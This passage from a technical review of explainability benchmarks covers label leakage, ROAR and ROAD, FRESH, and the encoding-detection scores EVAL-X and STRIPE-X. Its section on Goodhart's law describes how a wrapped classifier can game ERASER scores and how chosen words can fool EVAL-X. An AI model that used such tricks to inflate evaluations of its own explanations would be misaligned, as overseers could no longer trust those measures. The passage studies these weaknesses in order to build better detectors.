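This comparison supports their conclusion but cannot measure the leakage precisely, because the predictor's errors depend on which inputs a method selects. Puli and colleagues give an extreme example in which two inputs are pure noise. A faulty predictor assigns probability 1 to the label 1 when given only the first, and probability 0 when given only the second. An explanation that selects one or the other based on the remaining inputs gets a perfect score. A small error for SHAP-KL therefore does not guarantee a small error for LIME or SHAP-S.

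The retinal results are the hardest to interpret. Puli and colleagues cite them as an example of a badly estimated predictor making small explanations score higher than the full input. Bad estimation must be the cause for FastSHAP-KL, though this does not rule out leakage in the class-dependent methods. The choice of test images probably contributed. In the full dataset, 73.5 percent of the images were normal, but the test set had equal numbers of all five grades. Even a predictor that had perfectly learned the original frequencies would give the rarer grades too little probability on this test set, and Lemma 2 would not apply to its scores.

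### Results with the predicted class

Someone who needs an explanation usually does not know the true label, so Jethani and colleagues repeated the comparison, this time using the class-dependent methods to explain the predicted class. The table gives the area under each inclusion curve, where higher is better.

| Method | Electrocardiograms | Retinal images | Discharge summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
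| **Distribution-aware** | | | |
| FastSHAP-KL | −0.075 | −1.400 | −0.634 |
| REAL-X | −0.068 | −1.879 | – |
| SHAP-KL | −0.073 | −1.596 | −0.618 |
| **Explaining the predicted class** | | | |
| FastSHAP | −0.088 | −1.851 | −0.627 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.069 | −1.988 | – |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.128 | −1.443 | −0.635 |
| LIME | −0.095 | −1.594 | −0.614 |
| SHAP | −0.097 | −1.598 | −0.615 |
| SHAP-S | −0.095 | −1.623 | −0.614 |
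| SmoothGrad | −0.130 | −1.718 | −0.634 |

A distribution-aware method came first on the electrocardiograms and on the retinal images. On the electrocardiograms, REAL-X was only 0.001 ahead of Grad-CAM, well within the margin of error. On the retinal images, REAL-X was second from last. Half of the ten methods scored below −1.61 there, the score for giving each of the five grades a probability of 20 percent, so the predictor's probabilities fit the test set poorly.

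LIME and SHAP-S scored highest on the discharge summaries, but all the scores were close. The margins of error for LIME, SHAP, SHAP-S and SHAP-KL overlap, and the best score is only 0.08 above the −0.69 that a predictor would get without any text.

The theorem about the largest area therefore does not identify the best method in practice. None of the three distribution-aware methods maximises the area directly, because small changes in the scores usually leave the ranking unchanged, so the area provides no useful gradient for training. Jethani and colleagues recommend distribution-aware methods over explanations of the true label, but they express no preference between distribution-aware methods and explanations of the predicted class. In that case, they suggest drawing the model's inclusion curve and checking how much performance the model retains with the desired share of inputs.

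### When one class is the point

Jethani and colleagues also defend class-dependent methods for questions about a single class. For example, a chemist using a model to predict whether a molecule stops a bacterium from growing may want to know which parts of the molecule raise the predicted probability. Parts that lower it are less useful for designing a drug, so leaving them out of the explanation is reasonable.

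Here the chemist explains the same class for every molecule, whether or not the molecule works. The choice of class therefore carries no information about the label, and the scores depend only on the input. Lemma 2 applies again, so label leakage cannot occur, although the explanation may still make a particular molecule look better than it is.

A user who wants a balanced picture from a class-dependent method must look at the explanation for every class. For the retinal images, that means comparing five sets of scores per photograph, which Jethani and colleagues consider a significant and perhaps unrealistic burden. They leave open how best to evaluate an explanation of a single fixed class, since the inclusion curve measures how well the true label is predicted, whichever class that is.

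## Benchmarks that learn from the shape of the mask

ROAR retrains its network so that unfamiliar fill values don't distort the result, but retraining also lets the network learn where the filled pixels are. If their outline differs between classes, the network can classify an image from the outline.

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann et al., 2022) gives the example of deciding whether an object is on the left or right side of an image. A sensible attribution highlights the object, and ROAR replaces those pixels with a constant colour. The patch shows where the object was, so the retrained network can still give the right answer. Because accuracy doesn't fall, the attribution gets a bad score even though it is a good explanation.

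This explanation does not encode, because the highlighted pixels show the object, which is enough to explain why they were selected. ROAR deletes the pixels' values but leaves their outline, and a model can then use the outline to predict the label instead. A mask can therefore distort the score of a sound explanation.

KAR, which keeps the highlighted pixels and removes the rest, has the opposite problem. Rong and colleagues imagine a meaningless attribution that makes KAR remove pixels from the top of the image for one class and from the bottom for the other. The retrained network can tell the classes apart by the mask. Since KAR rewards high accuracy, this attribution gets the best possible score.

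### Separating the mask from the values

Rong and colleagues measure the two influences with mutual information. The mutual information between the label y and an altered image z is

I(y; z) = H(y) − H(y | z),

the average amount by which seeing z reduces uncertainty about y. To find how much z and the mask e(x) reveal together, one can start with either and add what the other contributes:

I(y; e(x)) + I(y; z | e(x)) = I(y; z) + I(y; e(x) | z).

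Rearranging gives their decomposition:

I(y; z) = I(y; z | e(x)) + I(y; e(x)) − I(y; e(x) | z).

The left side is the information available to the retrained network. Rong and colleagues call the terms on the right the feature information, I(y; z | e(x)), the mask information, I(y; e(x)), and the mitigator, I(y; e(x) | z). The mitigator is the information about y that the mask adds once the altered image is known. If the fill value never occurs in real images, the altered image reveals the whole mask, so the mitigator is zero and all the mask information counts towards the score.

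In the left-or-right example, suppose both sides are equally likely and the background is plain. The mask information is 0.69 nats, enough to determine the label, and the feature information is zero. If the patch is visible, the mitigator is also zero, so the altered image still contains all 0.69 nats. If the fill matches the background perfectly, the altered images look the same for both classes. The mitigator is then 0.69 nats and cancels the mask information, so the score correctly shows that no evidence remains.

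ROAR usually measures accuracy, and mutual information is only an approximate substitute for it. For example, with two equally common classes and half a bit (0.35 nats) of mutual information, the best possible accuracy can be anywhere from 75 to 89 percent.

### Classifying photographs from masks alone

Rong and colleagues tested for mask information on CIFAR-10. They used Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop, each in its plain form and in three variants that combine attributions from noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad averages these attributions, SmoothGrad-Squared averages their squares, and VarGrad takes their variance.

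The researchers then trained a network on the masks, without any pixel values. It classified almost 80 percent of the images correctly when the masks came from the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients. A network trained on the full photographs reached 84.5 percent, and random guessing among the ten classes would reach 10 percent.

This shows that the masks contain a lot of information about the class, but a retrained network can use that information only if it can recognise the filled pixels. Rong and colleagues therefore trained another small network to tell filled pixels from original ones. When the fill was a constant, this network made almost no errors, so the mitigator must have been close to zero.

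They conclude that pixel values have little effect on the evaluation. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because the remaining pixels may contain much of the same information as the mask, and the retrained network could use either. But the experiment does show that high accuracy after removal is weak evidence that an attribution missed the important pixels.

### Making the removed pixels harder to recognise

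To hide the mask, Rong and colleagues replace each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four direct neighbours each have a weight of 1/6 and the four diagonal ones 1/12. If the direct neighbours have a brightness of 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the new pixel gets 4 × 0.6/6 + 4 × 0.3/12 = 0.5. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, the method solves the equations for all of them together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network can't recognise the filled pixels by their exact relation to their neighbours.

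This procedure, called Noisy Linear Imputation, made filled pixels much harder to detect. A generative network that produces realistic completions hid them even better, but it took a lot of compute to train and sometimes added false details, such as new patterns on a dog's body. It also produced visible artefacts when 90 percent of the pixels were missing.

The table gives the accuracy after removing the pixels that the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients ranked highest.

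| Fill | New network trained? | 10% removed | 50% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Yes | 74.9% | 75.0% | 65.2% |
| Noisy linear | Yes | 69.7% | 67.5% | 60.4% |
| Constant | No | 44.1% | 14.7% | 10.9% |
| Noisy linear | No | 67.7% | 45.6% | 24.6% |

When the removed pixels were replaced with a constant value and the network was retrained, removing half the pixels reduced accuracy no more than removing a tenth. This would be expected if the network was using the shape of the mask to make its predictions. The retrained network was less accurate with the less visible fill than with the constant one, even though the images were more plausible.

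The change of fill also reversed part of the ranking among the four versions of Integrated Gradients.

| Fill | Pixels removed first | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Most important | Plain, VarGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared, SmoothGrad |
| Constant | Least important | SmoothGrad, plain, SmoothGrad-Squared, VarGrad |
| Noisy linear | Most important | SmoothGrad, plain, SmoothGrad-Squared, VarGrad |
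| Noisy linear | Least important | SmoothGrad, plain, SmoothGrad-Squared, VarGrad |

SmoothGrad, whose masks were very informative about the class, moved from last place to first in the test that removed the most important pixels. This casts doubt on one of the original ROAR results. Hooker and colleagues used a constant fill and found that SmoothGrad did worse than a single attribution, while SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random rankings. They used larger images, so the CIFAR-10 results don't overturn theirs, but mask information could explain at least part of SmoothGrad's poor result.

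Across all eight methods, the new fill made different versions of the benchmark agree more closely. The table gives the rank correlations.

| Rankings compared | Constant fill | Noisy linear fill |
|---|---|---|
| Most against least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most against least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With against without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
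| With against without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Rong and colleagues propose skipping retraining because it hardly changed the rankings once the fill was less visible. Their benchmark, Remove and Debias (ROAD), took 33 seconds to evaluate one attribution method, compared with 3,903 seconds for ROAR. Skipping retraining is justified only for rankings, because the original network was still much less accurate than a retrained one after losing half the pixels, as the accuracy table shows.

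Agreement between two tests also doesn't prove that either is right. Rong and colleagues note that some disagreement may be legitimate, since a method can be better at finding irrelevant pixels than important ones. On Food-101, a collection of larger food photographs, the new fill improved agreement between the two removal orders with retraining but slightly reduced it without retraining, as in ROAD.

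### Smoother attributions and later tests

Blurring an attribution can improve its score even though the blur uses no new information about the model or image. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that, on CIFAR-10, its own method did slightly worse under ROAR than Grad-CAM and another method with smooth attributions. After smoothing, its attributions did as well as theirs.

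*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* examines this effect using the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. A blurred attribution therefore can't contain more information about the model than the original. Yet blurring the attribution, or replacing each score with the highest score nearby, also improved ROAD results in most comparisons. The paper concludes that ROAD's less visible fill does not by itself remove sensitivity to the shape of the mask.

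This sensitivity could arise without label information in the mask, because neighbouring pixels are highly correlated. A network can infer a single missing pixel from those around it, but a large hole removes information that is harder to recover. Blurring groups the removed pixels into larger holes. It may also improve the ranking itself by averaging out noise, and the data processing inequality does not rule out such an improvement.

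*F-Fidelity* (2024) proposes another evaluation framework and tests it on explanations whose correct ranking is known. The researchers take the output of one explanation method and add increasing amounts of random noise, so each version should be worse than the one before. They report that, on images, time series and text, F-Fidelity recovers this order better than existing scores.

This is a more direct test than agreement between two benchmarks, but it doesn't show whether a score detects encoding. Random changes to an encoding explanation would disrupt its code as well as its choice of values, so a score that rewarded the code could still rank the changed versions correctly.

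### A top score without reading the mask

Puli and colleagues prove that ROAR can give its best score to an encoding explanation even when the mask carries no information about the label. They use the example in which x3 determines whether the label copies x1 or x2, and the explanation highlights the copied input but hides x3. ROAR gives its best score when the remaining inputs and the visible mask are independent of the label, which the proof shows is true in this example.

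1. Suppose that x3 = 1, so the label copies x1 with probability 0.9. ROAR removes x1 and leaves x2 and x3.
2. The label does not depend on x2 in this case. The missing x1 is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the label is 1 with probability (0.1 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.5, whatever the value of x2.
3. If x3 = 0, the same argument applies with x1 and x2 swapped.
4. The value of x3 doesn't help either, because the label has a probability of 0.5 in both cases. The mask reveals only x3, so the remaining inputs and mask together say nothing about the label.

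The next table extends the calculation to other explanations of the same data. It gives the best log-likelihood a retrained network could reach after ROAR removes the highlighted inputs. A lower value means a better ROAR score for the explanation.

| Inputs that the method highlights | Encodes? | Score from the remaining inputs |
|---|---|---|
| The input that the label copies | Yes | −0.693 |
| x3 and the input that the label copies | No | −0.693 |
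| All three | No | −0.693 |
| Always x1 | No | −0.509 |
| Always x3 | No | −0.509 |

ROAR does not distinguish the encoding explanation from the one that also shows x3. If it removes only one input, it scores a ranking that starts with the copied input higher than one that starts with x3. The simulations by Puli and colleagues agree with the proof. On two datasets, ROAR scored both the encoding explanation and the explanation with all inputs at about −0.69. It also gave some encoding explanations of dog-and-cat images the top score.

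Noisy Linear Imputation would not solve this problem, because the retrained network gains nothing from the mask. The mask information in Rong and colleagues' decomposition is zero here, and a network trained on the masks alone would be right only half the time. ROAR correctly detects that the explanation removes the input needed for the prediction, but it doesn't test whether someone who sees that input can tell why it matters.

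ROAR does reject some codes. In the pneumonia example, removing height or hair colour leaves the symptoms and laboratory values, so a retrained network can still predict the disease, and the explanation gets a poor score. KAR would give the same explanation its best score, because its network could predict the disease from the mask.

### FRESH predicts from the selected text

Puli and colleagues describe FRESH as similar to ROAR, except that it deletes the highlighted inputs instead of masking them before predicting from the rest. They therefore apply the same proof to it. But the method in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* predicts from the highlighted text, as KAR does from highlighted pixels. It has three parts:

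- a support model, which learns to classify full texts and supplies an importance score for each word;
- an extractor, which uses the scores to select separate words or a continuous passage;
- a classifier, trained and tested only on the extracted text.

The proof about the remaining inputs does not apply to this procedure, but FRESH can still give an encoding explanation the best score. In the three-input example, suppose the classifier receives only the copied value, with no indication of whether it came from x1 or x2. When trained on these selections, it will learn to predict this value with 90 percent confidence and reach −0.325, the best possible score, whereas a perfectly trained EVAL-X predictor would reach only −0.441.

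Deleting the unselected words prevents some ways of encoding the class by position. If a selector highlights "the" near the beginning of positive reviews and another "the" near the end of negative ones, the extracted text is the same for both. But if it highlights a comma for one class and a full stop for the other, the classifier can still learn the code.

FRESH is less likely than joint training to develop such a code, because the extractor receives no feedback from the final classifier. However, the importance scores come from a model that reads the full text, so an unselected word can affect the selection. These scores can be attention weights, and Puli and colleagues construct an attention model in which selecting the input with the highest weight gives an encoding explanation. A third input, which the explanation leaves out, determines whether x1 or x2 gets that weight, even though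 the model's predictions are close to the best possible.

FRESH guarantees only that the final classifier uses no words outside the extracted text. The paper acknowledges that the method cannot readily explain why it selected that text. The next table compares the best FRESH results with those of Lei and colleagues' method and of a classifier that reads the full text. The scores are F1 averaged over the classes, with a maximum of 1.

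| Task | Text kept | Full text | FRESH | Lei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of sentences | 20% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| News topics | 20% | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Results of medical trials | 10% | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Answers to questions about a passage | 20% | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

We cannot tell from these scores how much of the information came from the words themselves, because the classifier trained on the same extractor's selections. A test with human readers gives some indication, since they had no chance to learn a code. Three people judged each of 100 extracts per task. For film reviews, their majority answers were correct for 92 percent of the continuous passages FRESH selected and 84 percent of random passages of the same length. For the questions, the figures were 69 and 65 percent, a difference too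 small to mean much with 100 examples.

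## Scores meant to catch encoding, and how they can be gamed

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* that scores on ERASER, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, can rise sharply even when the explanations stay the same. They then attacked EVAL-X, which Jethani and colleagues had designed to detect encoding. Goodhart's law is the rule that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it.

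### Higher scores for the same explanations

ERASER runs the classifier on parts of each text. Let c be the classifier's confidence in its predicted label when it reads the whole text. The two scores are

sufficiency = confidence from the highlighted words alone − c,

comprehensiveness = c − confidence from the other words.

Hsia and colleagues use this version, in which higher is better for both scores. Suppose a classifier is 70 percent confident that a review is positive, and 40 percent confident once the highlighted words are removed. Comprehensiveness is then 0.3. It could reach 0.7 if the confidence fell to zero, and sufficiency could reach 0.3, so the two scores can never add up to more than 1.

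A second model can learn to recognise a handful of highlighted words or a review with words missing, because neither reads like a normal review. The attack wraps the original classifier as follows.

1. Train a detector to tell apart complete texts, highlighted words on their own, and texts that lack their highlighted words. For the last two, it also has to work out which label the classifier gave the complete text.
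2. For a complete text, return the classifier's usual output.
3. For highlighted words from a text that the classifier called positive, answer "positive" with a confidence of 1.
4. For the rest of such a text, give "positive" a confidence of 0.

If the detector makes no mistakes, predictions and explanations for complete texts stay the same. Hsia and colleagues tried this on film reviews and on yes-or-no questions about a passage, highlighting the top 10 percent of words. The table shows the comprehensiveness scores.

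| How the words were chosen | Film reviews, before | Film reviews, after | Questions, before | Questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| At random | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.65 |

Sufficiency had less room to rise, and on average it gained only 0.05 for the film reviews and 0.20 for the questions. With LIME on the questions, the two scores together reached the maximum of 1.00, although the classifier was poor, with an F1 of 58.4 out of 100.

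After the attack, random highlighting scored higher than any of the real methods had before the attack. The paper reports identical figures for random highlighting on both datasets, which may be a copying error, but the wrapper also raised random highlighting's comprehensiveness to at least 0.65 on three other datasets.

The wrapper does not change which inputs the explanations select, so it does not make them encode. It works because ERASER runs the classifier on texts unlike those it normally receives, and whoever builds the classifier can choose its outputs for those texts.

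### Words chosen to match a prediction

The wrapper does not work against EVAL-X, which uses a separate predictor trained on randomly masked inputs, so Hsia and colleagues changed the explanations instead. Jethani and colleagues had suggested that a method that encodes would have much lower accuracy under EVAL-X than its own reported accuracy, so the attack counts as successful if accuracy falls by no more than 10 percent.

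The first attack compares how often each word appears in positive and in negative training reviews. A word found in 6 percent of positive reviews and 2 percent of negative ones has a ratio of 3 in favour of "positive". To explain a new review, the attack highlights the words with the highest ratios for the label the classifier predicted.

| Words highlighted | Accuracy with the EVAL-X predictor |
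|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5% |
| 5 | 77.6% |
| 10 | 83.7% |
| 20 | 89.4% |
| 50 | 91.7% |
| 100 | 92.4% |

The classifier's own accuracy was 92.5 percent, so the attack succeeds from ten words upwards.

The second attack queries the EVAL-X predictor with the words of a review, one at a time, until one produces the desired label. If every review has such a word, accuracy under EVAL-X equals the classifier's accuracy. An attacker without access to the predictor can train imitations of it on the same data and combine their votes. With four imitations, highlighting one word gave 84.0 percent accuracy under EVAL-X, compared with 89.0 percent for the attack's own predictions. With 100 words, the accuracies were 91.0 and 92.5 percent.

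How much this damages EVAL-X depends on what the explanation is for. The attacks use nothing from the classifier except its answer, so they cannot show how it reached that answer. But EVAL-X can also be used to explain the data, and for that purpose words that are much more common in positive reviews are real evidence. Someone who sees 100 such words and concludes that the review is probably positive is right about what those words usually mean. However, the attack searched only for words that favor one answer, and the review may contain just as many that favor the other.

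### The word "terrible" in a film review

Both attacks are forms of prediction-based encoding, which Puli and colleagues illustrate with reviews that mention both a film and the writer's day. The table lists the four possible reviews and shows a method that, when the film was bad, highlights the word "terrible" if the review contains it.

| Day | Film | Sentiment about the film | Highlights "terrible"? |
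|---|---|---|---|
| Terrible | Good | Positive | No |
| Terrible | Not great | Negative | Yes |
| Not great | Terrible | Negative | Yes |
| Not great | Not great | Negative | The word does not occur |

In the second review, the method predicts negative sentiment from "not great", which describes the film. It then highlights "terrible", which describes the day, because that word is a stronger sign of a bad review in ordinary English.

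The two-part test from earlier confirms that this method encodes. "Terrible" is always the fourth word, whether it describes the day or the film, so its position doesn't show which one it describes. If the four reviews are equally common, 67 percent of those with "terrible" in fourth place are negative, but all of those where the method highlights the word are negative. The word therefore doesn't determine whether the method selects it, and the selection adds information about the label.

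The method's choice makes sense only with a wider range of reviews. Among these four alone, "not great" would be the better sign because it occurs only in negative reviews.

For a label that is 0 or 1, the general rule is to highlight the single input i with

- the highest q(y = 1 | x_i), if q(y = 1 | x) is above 0.5;
- the lowest q(y = 1 | x_i), otherwise.

This kind of encoding produces explanations that look sensible, unlike a code built from commas or corner pixels, because the highlighted input usually goes with the label. It is also harder to penalise, because a predictor that uses only the values often matches the method's conclusion.

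### Weak and strong detection

Puli and colleagues respond to the attacks by asking which explanations get the best possible score, and they distinguish two standards an evaluation might meet.

- **Weak detection:** every explanation with the best possible score is non-encoding.
- **Strong detection:** every non-encoding explanation scores higher than every encoding one.

ROAR meets neither standard, because it gives its best score to the encoding explanation in the three-input example. EVAL-X meets the first standard but not the second, if it uses the log-likelihood and a perfectly trained predictor.

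The proof for EVAL-X compares the prediction from the highlighted values with the prediction from the whole input.

1. The highest possible EVAL-X score is the average of log q(y | x). An explanation that highlights everything reaches it.
2. For any other explanation, the shortfall is the average of KL(q(y | x) ‖ q(y | x_v)), where v is the selection for x. A KL divergence is never negative, so the shortfall is zero only if q(y | x) = q(y | x_v) for almost every input.
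3. Take all the inputs that share an explanation (v, a). Their hidden values may differ, but by step 2 they all give the label the same probabilities, q(y | x_v = a). The average over these inputs must therefore be the same too: q(y | x_v = a, E_v = 1) = q(y | x_v = a).
4. Learning that the method selected v does not change the probabilities of the label, so the explanation does not encode.

In the three-input example, the label copies x1 or x2 with probability 0.9, and x3 determines which. If the method shows only the copied input, we can predict the label with 90 percent confidence from the full input but only 70 percent from the shown value. The shortfall is 0.9 log(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.3) = 0.116 nats, which is the gap between −0.325 and −0.441.

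The theorem is of limited help because highlighting the whole input is the surest way to get the best score. Tests of explanations written in sentences can have a similar loophole. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) examines a test that inserts words into a text and, when they change a model's prediction, checks whether the model's explanation mentions them. A model that repeats the entire input as its explanation always passes. The paper calls a score gameable if a model can reach it even when what its explanations mention is statistically unrelated to what affected its predictions.

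### When only one input may be shown

An explanation has to be short to be useful, so researchers usually limit how many inputs it can highlight. This limit may rule out every explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score, in which case the theorem does not apply to the highest-scoring explanation that remains.

In the three-input example, an explanation has to show two inputs to score −0.325. If it can show only one, it scores −0.441 by showing the copied input, −0.611 by always showing x1, and −0.693 by always showing x3. EVAL-X is therefore not a strong detector, because the first of these explanations encodes and still scores higher than the other two, which do not.

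Puli and colleagues also prove that no one-input explanation scores above −0.441. For each input, the options are as follows.

- Show an input whose value matches the more likely label, for an average score of −0.441.
- Show x3, for −0.693.
- Show an input whose value is the opposite of the more likely label, for −1.119.

The first option is always available. When x1 and x2 differ, only the copied input matches, so the method has to use x3 to choose between them. Every one-input explanation with the top score therefore encodes, and an exhaustive search for the best short explanation under EVAL-X would certainly find an encoding one.

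### Accuracy and AUROC

The guarantee also depends on using the log-likelihood rather than accuracy. A predictor that sees only the copied value is right 90 percent of the time, the same as one that sees all three inputs. The only difference is that the first is less confident, which accuracy doesn't measure.

AUROC has the same weakness. It is the probability that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, counting ties as half. The full input gives each case a probability of 0.9 or 0.1, and the copied value alone gives 0.7 or 0.3. Both put the cases in the same order, so both have an AUROC of 0.90. In Puli and colleagues' simulations, several encoding explanations matched the best explanation on both measures.

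The attacks on EVAL-X therefore do not contradict the theorem. Hsia and colleagues measured accuracy and AUROC, on which an encoding explanation can equal the best possible score. Using the log-likelihood instead would remove this problem, but not the one with short explanations.

### When the predictor is wrong

In Puli and colleagues' example from the discussion of label leakage, a badly estimated predictor gives a perfect score to an explanation that highlights only noise. The explanation highlights one of two noise inputs, x1 for label 1 and x4 for label 0. It scores 0, whereas a correct predictor would give it −0.693.

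A smaller error can also raise the score. Suppose the predictor gives label 1 a probability of 0.6 from x1 alone and label 0 a probability of 0.6 from x4 alone, when both should be 0.5. The same explanation now scores log 0.6 = −0.511, well above the score for always showing x1 in the three-input example, although neither highlighted input contains any information about the label.

The second attack by Hsia and colleagues can find such errors because it searches for any word that produces the right output, whether the reason is sound or mistaken. Imitations trained on the same data may share some of the mistakes. When the researchers used one imitation instead of four, a single word gave an average accuracy of 82.1 percent, but the results varied between versions of the EVAL-X predictor with a standard deviation of about 11 points, so some words evidently worked on one version and not on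 another.

Puli and colleagues suggest better uncertainty estimates as a remedy, and training methods that make a predictor rely less on accidental patterns. Neither would help with short explanations, which can encode and still score well even when the predictor is perfect.

### Measuring how much a selection encodes

To penalise encoding directly, Puli and colleagues turn their definition into a quantity, which they call ENCODE-METER:

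ϕ(e) = the average, over explanations (v, a), of I(E_v; y | x_v = a).

The term inside the average is the mutual information between the label and the selection indicator, given the values a. The average is zero if and only if the explanation does not encode.

The three-input example shows how to calculate it. Suppose the explanation is x1 = 1. Given this value, the label is 1 with probability 0.7, so its entropy is 0.611 nats. Half the time the method selected x1, which raises the probability to 0.9 and lowers the entropy to 0.325. The other half of the time it did not, and the entropy is 0.693. The mutual information is

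0.611 − (0.325 + 0.693) / 2 = 0.102 nats.

The other explanations give the same result by symmetry, so ϕ(e) is also 0.102.

STRIPE-X, short for "strongly information-penalized evaluator", subtracts a multiple of this from the EVAL-X score:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × ϕ(e).

The weight α was 20 in all the paper's experiments, so the encoding explanation scores −0.441 − 20 × 0.102 = −2.48. The next table gives scores for other explanations, calculated the same way. The explanation in the second row shows whichever of x1 and x2 matches the more likely label, and x1 if both do. The last row is the pneumonia example, in which the method highlights height or hair colour.

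| Inputs that the method highlights | EVAL-X | ENCODE-METER | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input that the label copies | −0.441 | 0.102 | −2.48 |
| An input that matches the more likely label | −0.441 | 0.224 | −4.91 |
| x3 and the input that the label copies | −0.325 | 0 | −0.325 |
| Always x1 | −0.611 | 0 | −0.611 |
| Always x3 | −0.693 | 0 | −0.693 |
| Height or hair colour | −0.693 | 0.368 | −8.05 |

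The methods in the first two rows have the same EVAL-X score, but the second encodes more than twice as much. If the second method does not show x1 = 1, the label is probably 0, whereas with the first method it would be equally likely to be 0 or 1.

A non-encoding explanation cannot score below −H(y), the score for predicting with no inputs, because the values of the inputs it highlights cannot on average make an ideal predictor worse. For a balanced binary label, this bound is −0.693. A STRIPE-X score below the bound indicates encoding, even without another explanation for comparison, but a score above it does not rule out encoding.

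### Estimating the measure

In real data nobody knows the probabilities, so Puli and colleagues estimate them with two trained models. They first rewrite the mutual information as

I(E_v; y | x_v = a) is the average of KL(q(E_v | x_v = a, y) ‖ q(E_v | x_v = a)) over labels y drawn from q(y | x_v = a).

This measures how much easier it becomes to guess the selection once the label is known. In the example, someone who knows only that x1 = 1 would put the chance that the method selected x1 at 50 percent. That chance rises to 64 percent if they learn that the label is 1 and falls to 17 percent if they learn that it is 0. The two divergences are 0.041 and 0.243 nats. Weighted by 0.7 and 0.3, they again average 0.102.

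The procedure has four steps.

1. Train the EVAL-X predictor on masks that have no connection to the input or label. In this version, they are masks that the explanation method produces, but assigned to inputs at random.
2. Train a second model to guess which selection the method made for an input. It receives some of the input's values and an extra entry, which contains either the true label or a marker meaning "unknown". One model thus learns both of the probabilities in the formula.
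3. For each explanation in the test set, draw several labels from the EVAL-X predictor. For each label, calculate the divergence between the second model's guess with that label and its guess without one. Average the results to get ENCODE-METER.
4. Multiply this average by α and subtract it from the EVAL-X score.

The second model has to be retrained for every explanation method. Training a single generative model to fill in the hidden inputs, given the visible values and a label, avoids this. Running the explanation method on many completions from this model shows how often it would select v for each label. This saves training but requires computing many more explanations, which is slow for a method like SHAP.

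Errors matter more here than in EVAL-X because the weight multiplies them. If the second model overestimates ENCODE-METER by 0.01 nats, a weight of 20 lowers the score by 0.2 nats, which would put a sound explanation with a true score of −0.5 below the −0.693 threshold. A smaller weight reduces this danger but lets more encoding explanations through, as Puli and colleagues acknowledge.

### Simulated experiments

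Puli and colleagues first tested the scores on two artificial datasets with five inputs. One is the coin-flip dataset from their two-part test, which adds the noise inputs x4 and x5 to the three-input example. In the other, x3 is still a coin flip but the remaining inputs are continuous. The probability that the label is 1 rises smoothly with x1 when x3 = 1 and with x2 when x3 = 0.

They scored the position-based, prediction-based and marginal explanations from that test and, for comparison, a non-encoding explanation that always highlights x1. The position-based explanation highlights x4 if the full input favours label 1 and x5 otherwise, while the marginal one highlights x1 or x2 depending on x3.

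The researchers could estimate EVAL-X without training a predictor because the inputs are independent and the rule for the label is known. They redrew the hidden inputs 500 times and averaged the predictions. To estimate ENCODE-METER, they used small decision trees.

All three encoding explanations had EVAL-X scores below the best possible score, in line with the theorem. But EVAL-X wrongly ranked the marginal explanation, which scored about −0.4, above the constant explanation, which always shows x1 and scored about −0.6. STRIPE-X scored all three encoding explanations below −0.69 on both datasets, and the constant explanation above −0.69.

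The researchers also applied REAL-X with a limit of one input. On the coin-flip data, they went through every possible input and picked the selection with the highest log-likelihood, so a badly trained selector could not have caused any fault in the result. REAL-X made the same choice as the marginal explanation on at least 80 percent of inputs in the simulations. Perfect agreement was unlikely on the coin-flip data because x1 and x2 are equally good choices whenever their values are equal. STRIPE-X scored the REAL-X explanation below the threshold too. Although REAL-X was designed to prevent encoding, the best solution to its objective here was an encoding explanation.

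These results support the calculations, but they are a mild test of STRIPE-X. Puli and colleagues say they chose a weight of 20 because it gave known encoding explanations lower scores than known non-encoding ones. The experiments show that a suitable weight exists for these cases, but they give less evidence about whether 20 would suit an explanation when we don't know whether it is encoding.

### How large the weight must be

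Puli and colleagues prove that for any encoding explanation and any non-encoding one, STRIPE-X ranks the non-encoding explanation higher if the weight is large enough.

1. The EVAL-X score of the encoding explanation is at most −H(y | x), so its STRIPE-X score is at most −H(y | x) − α × ϕ(e).
2. The non-encoding explanation has no penalty, so it scores at least −H(y).
3. The second score is higher if α × ϕ(e) is greater than H(y) − H(y | x), which is I(y; x), the information about the label in the full input.

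The proof therefore requires a weight above I(y; x) / ϕ(e). In the three-input example this is 0.368 / 0.102 = 3.6, so a weight of 20 is more than enough. But explanations that encode less have a smaller ϕ(e) and so need a larger weight. Strong detection, as defined, requires one score that ranks all explanations correctly, while the theorem shows only that each pair of explanations has a weight that works for that pair.

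With a balanced binary label, I(y; x) can be as high as 0.693 nats. At a weight of 20, the proof then covers only explanations with an ENCODE-METER score above 0.693 / 20 ≈ 0.035 nats. Below that, STRIPE-X may still rank explanations correctly, but without a guarantee.

A small change to the three-input example gives the wrong order. The change adds ten noise inputs and an eleventh input that contains a random whole number from 1 to 10. The method still highlights the input that the label copies, but now also highlights the useless noise input whose index is that number. The EVAL-X score is still −0.441, and someone who knows the rule can still raise their confidence from 70 to 90 percent.

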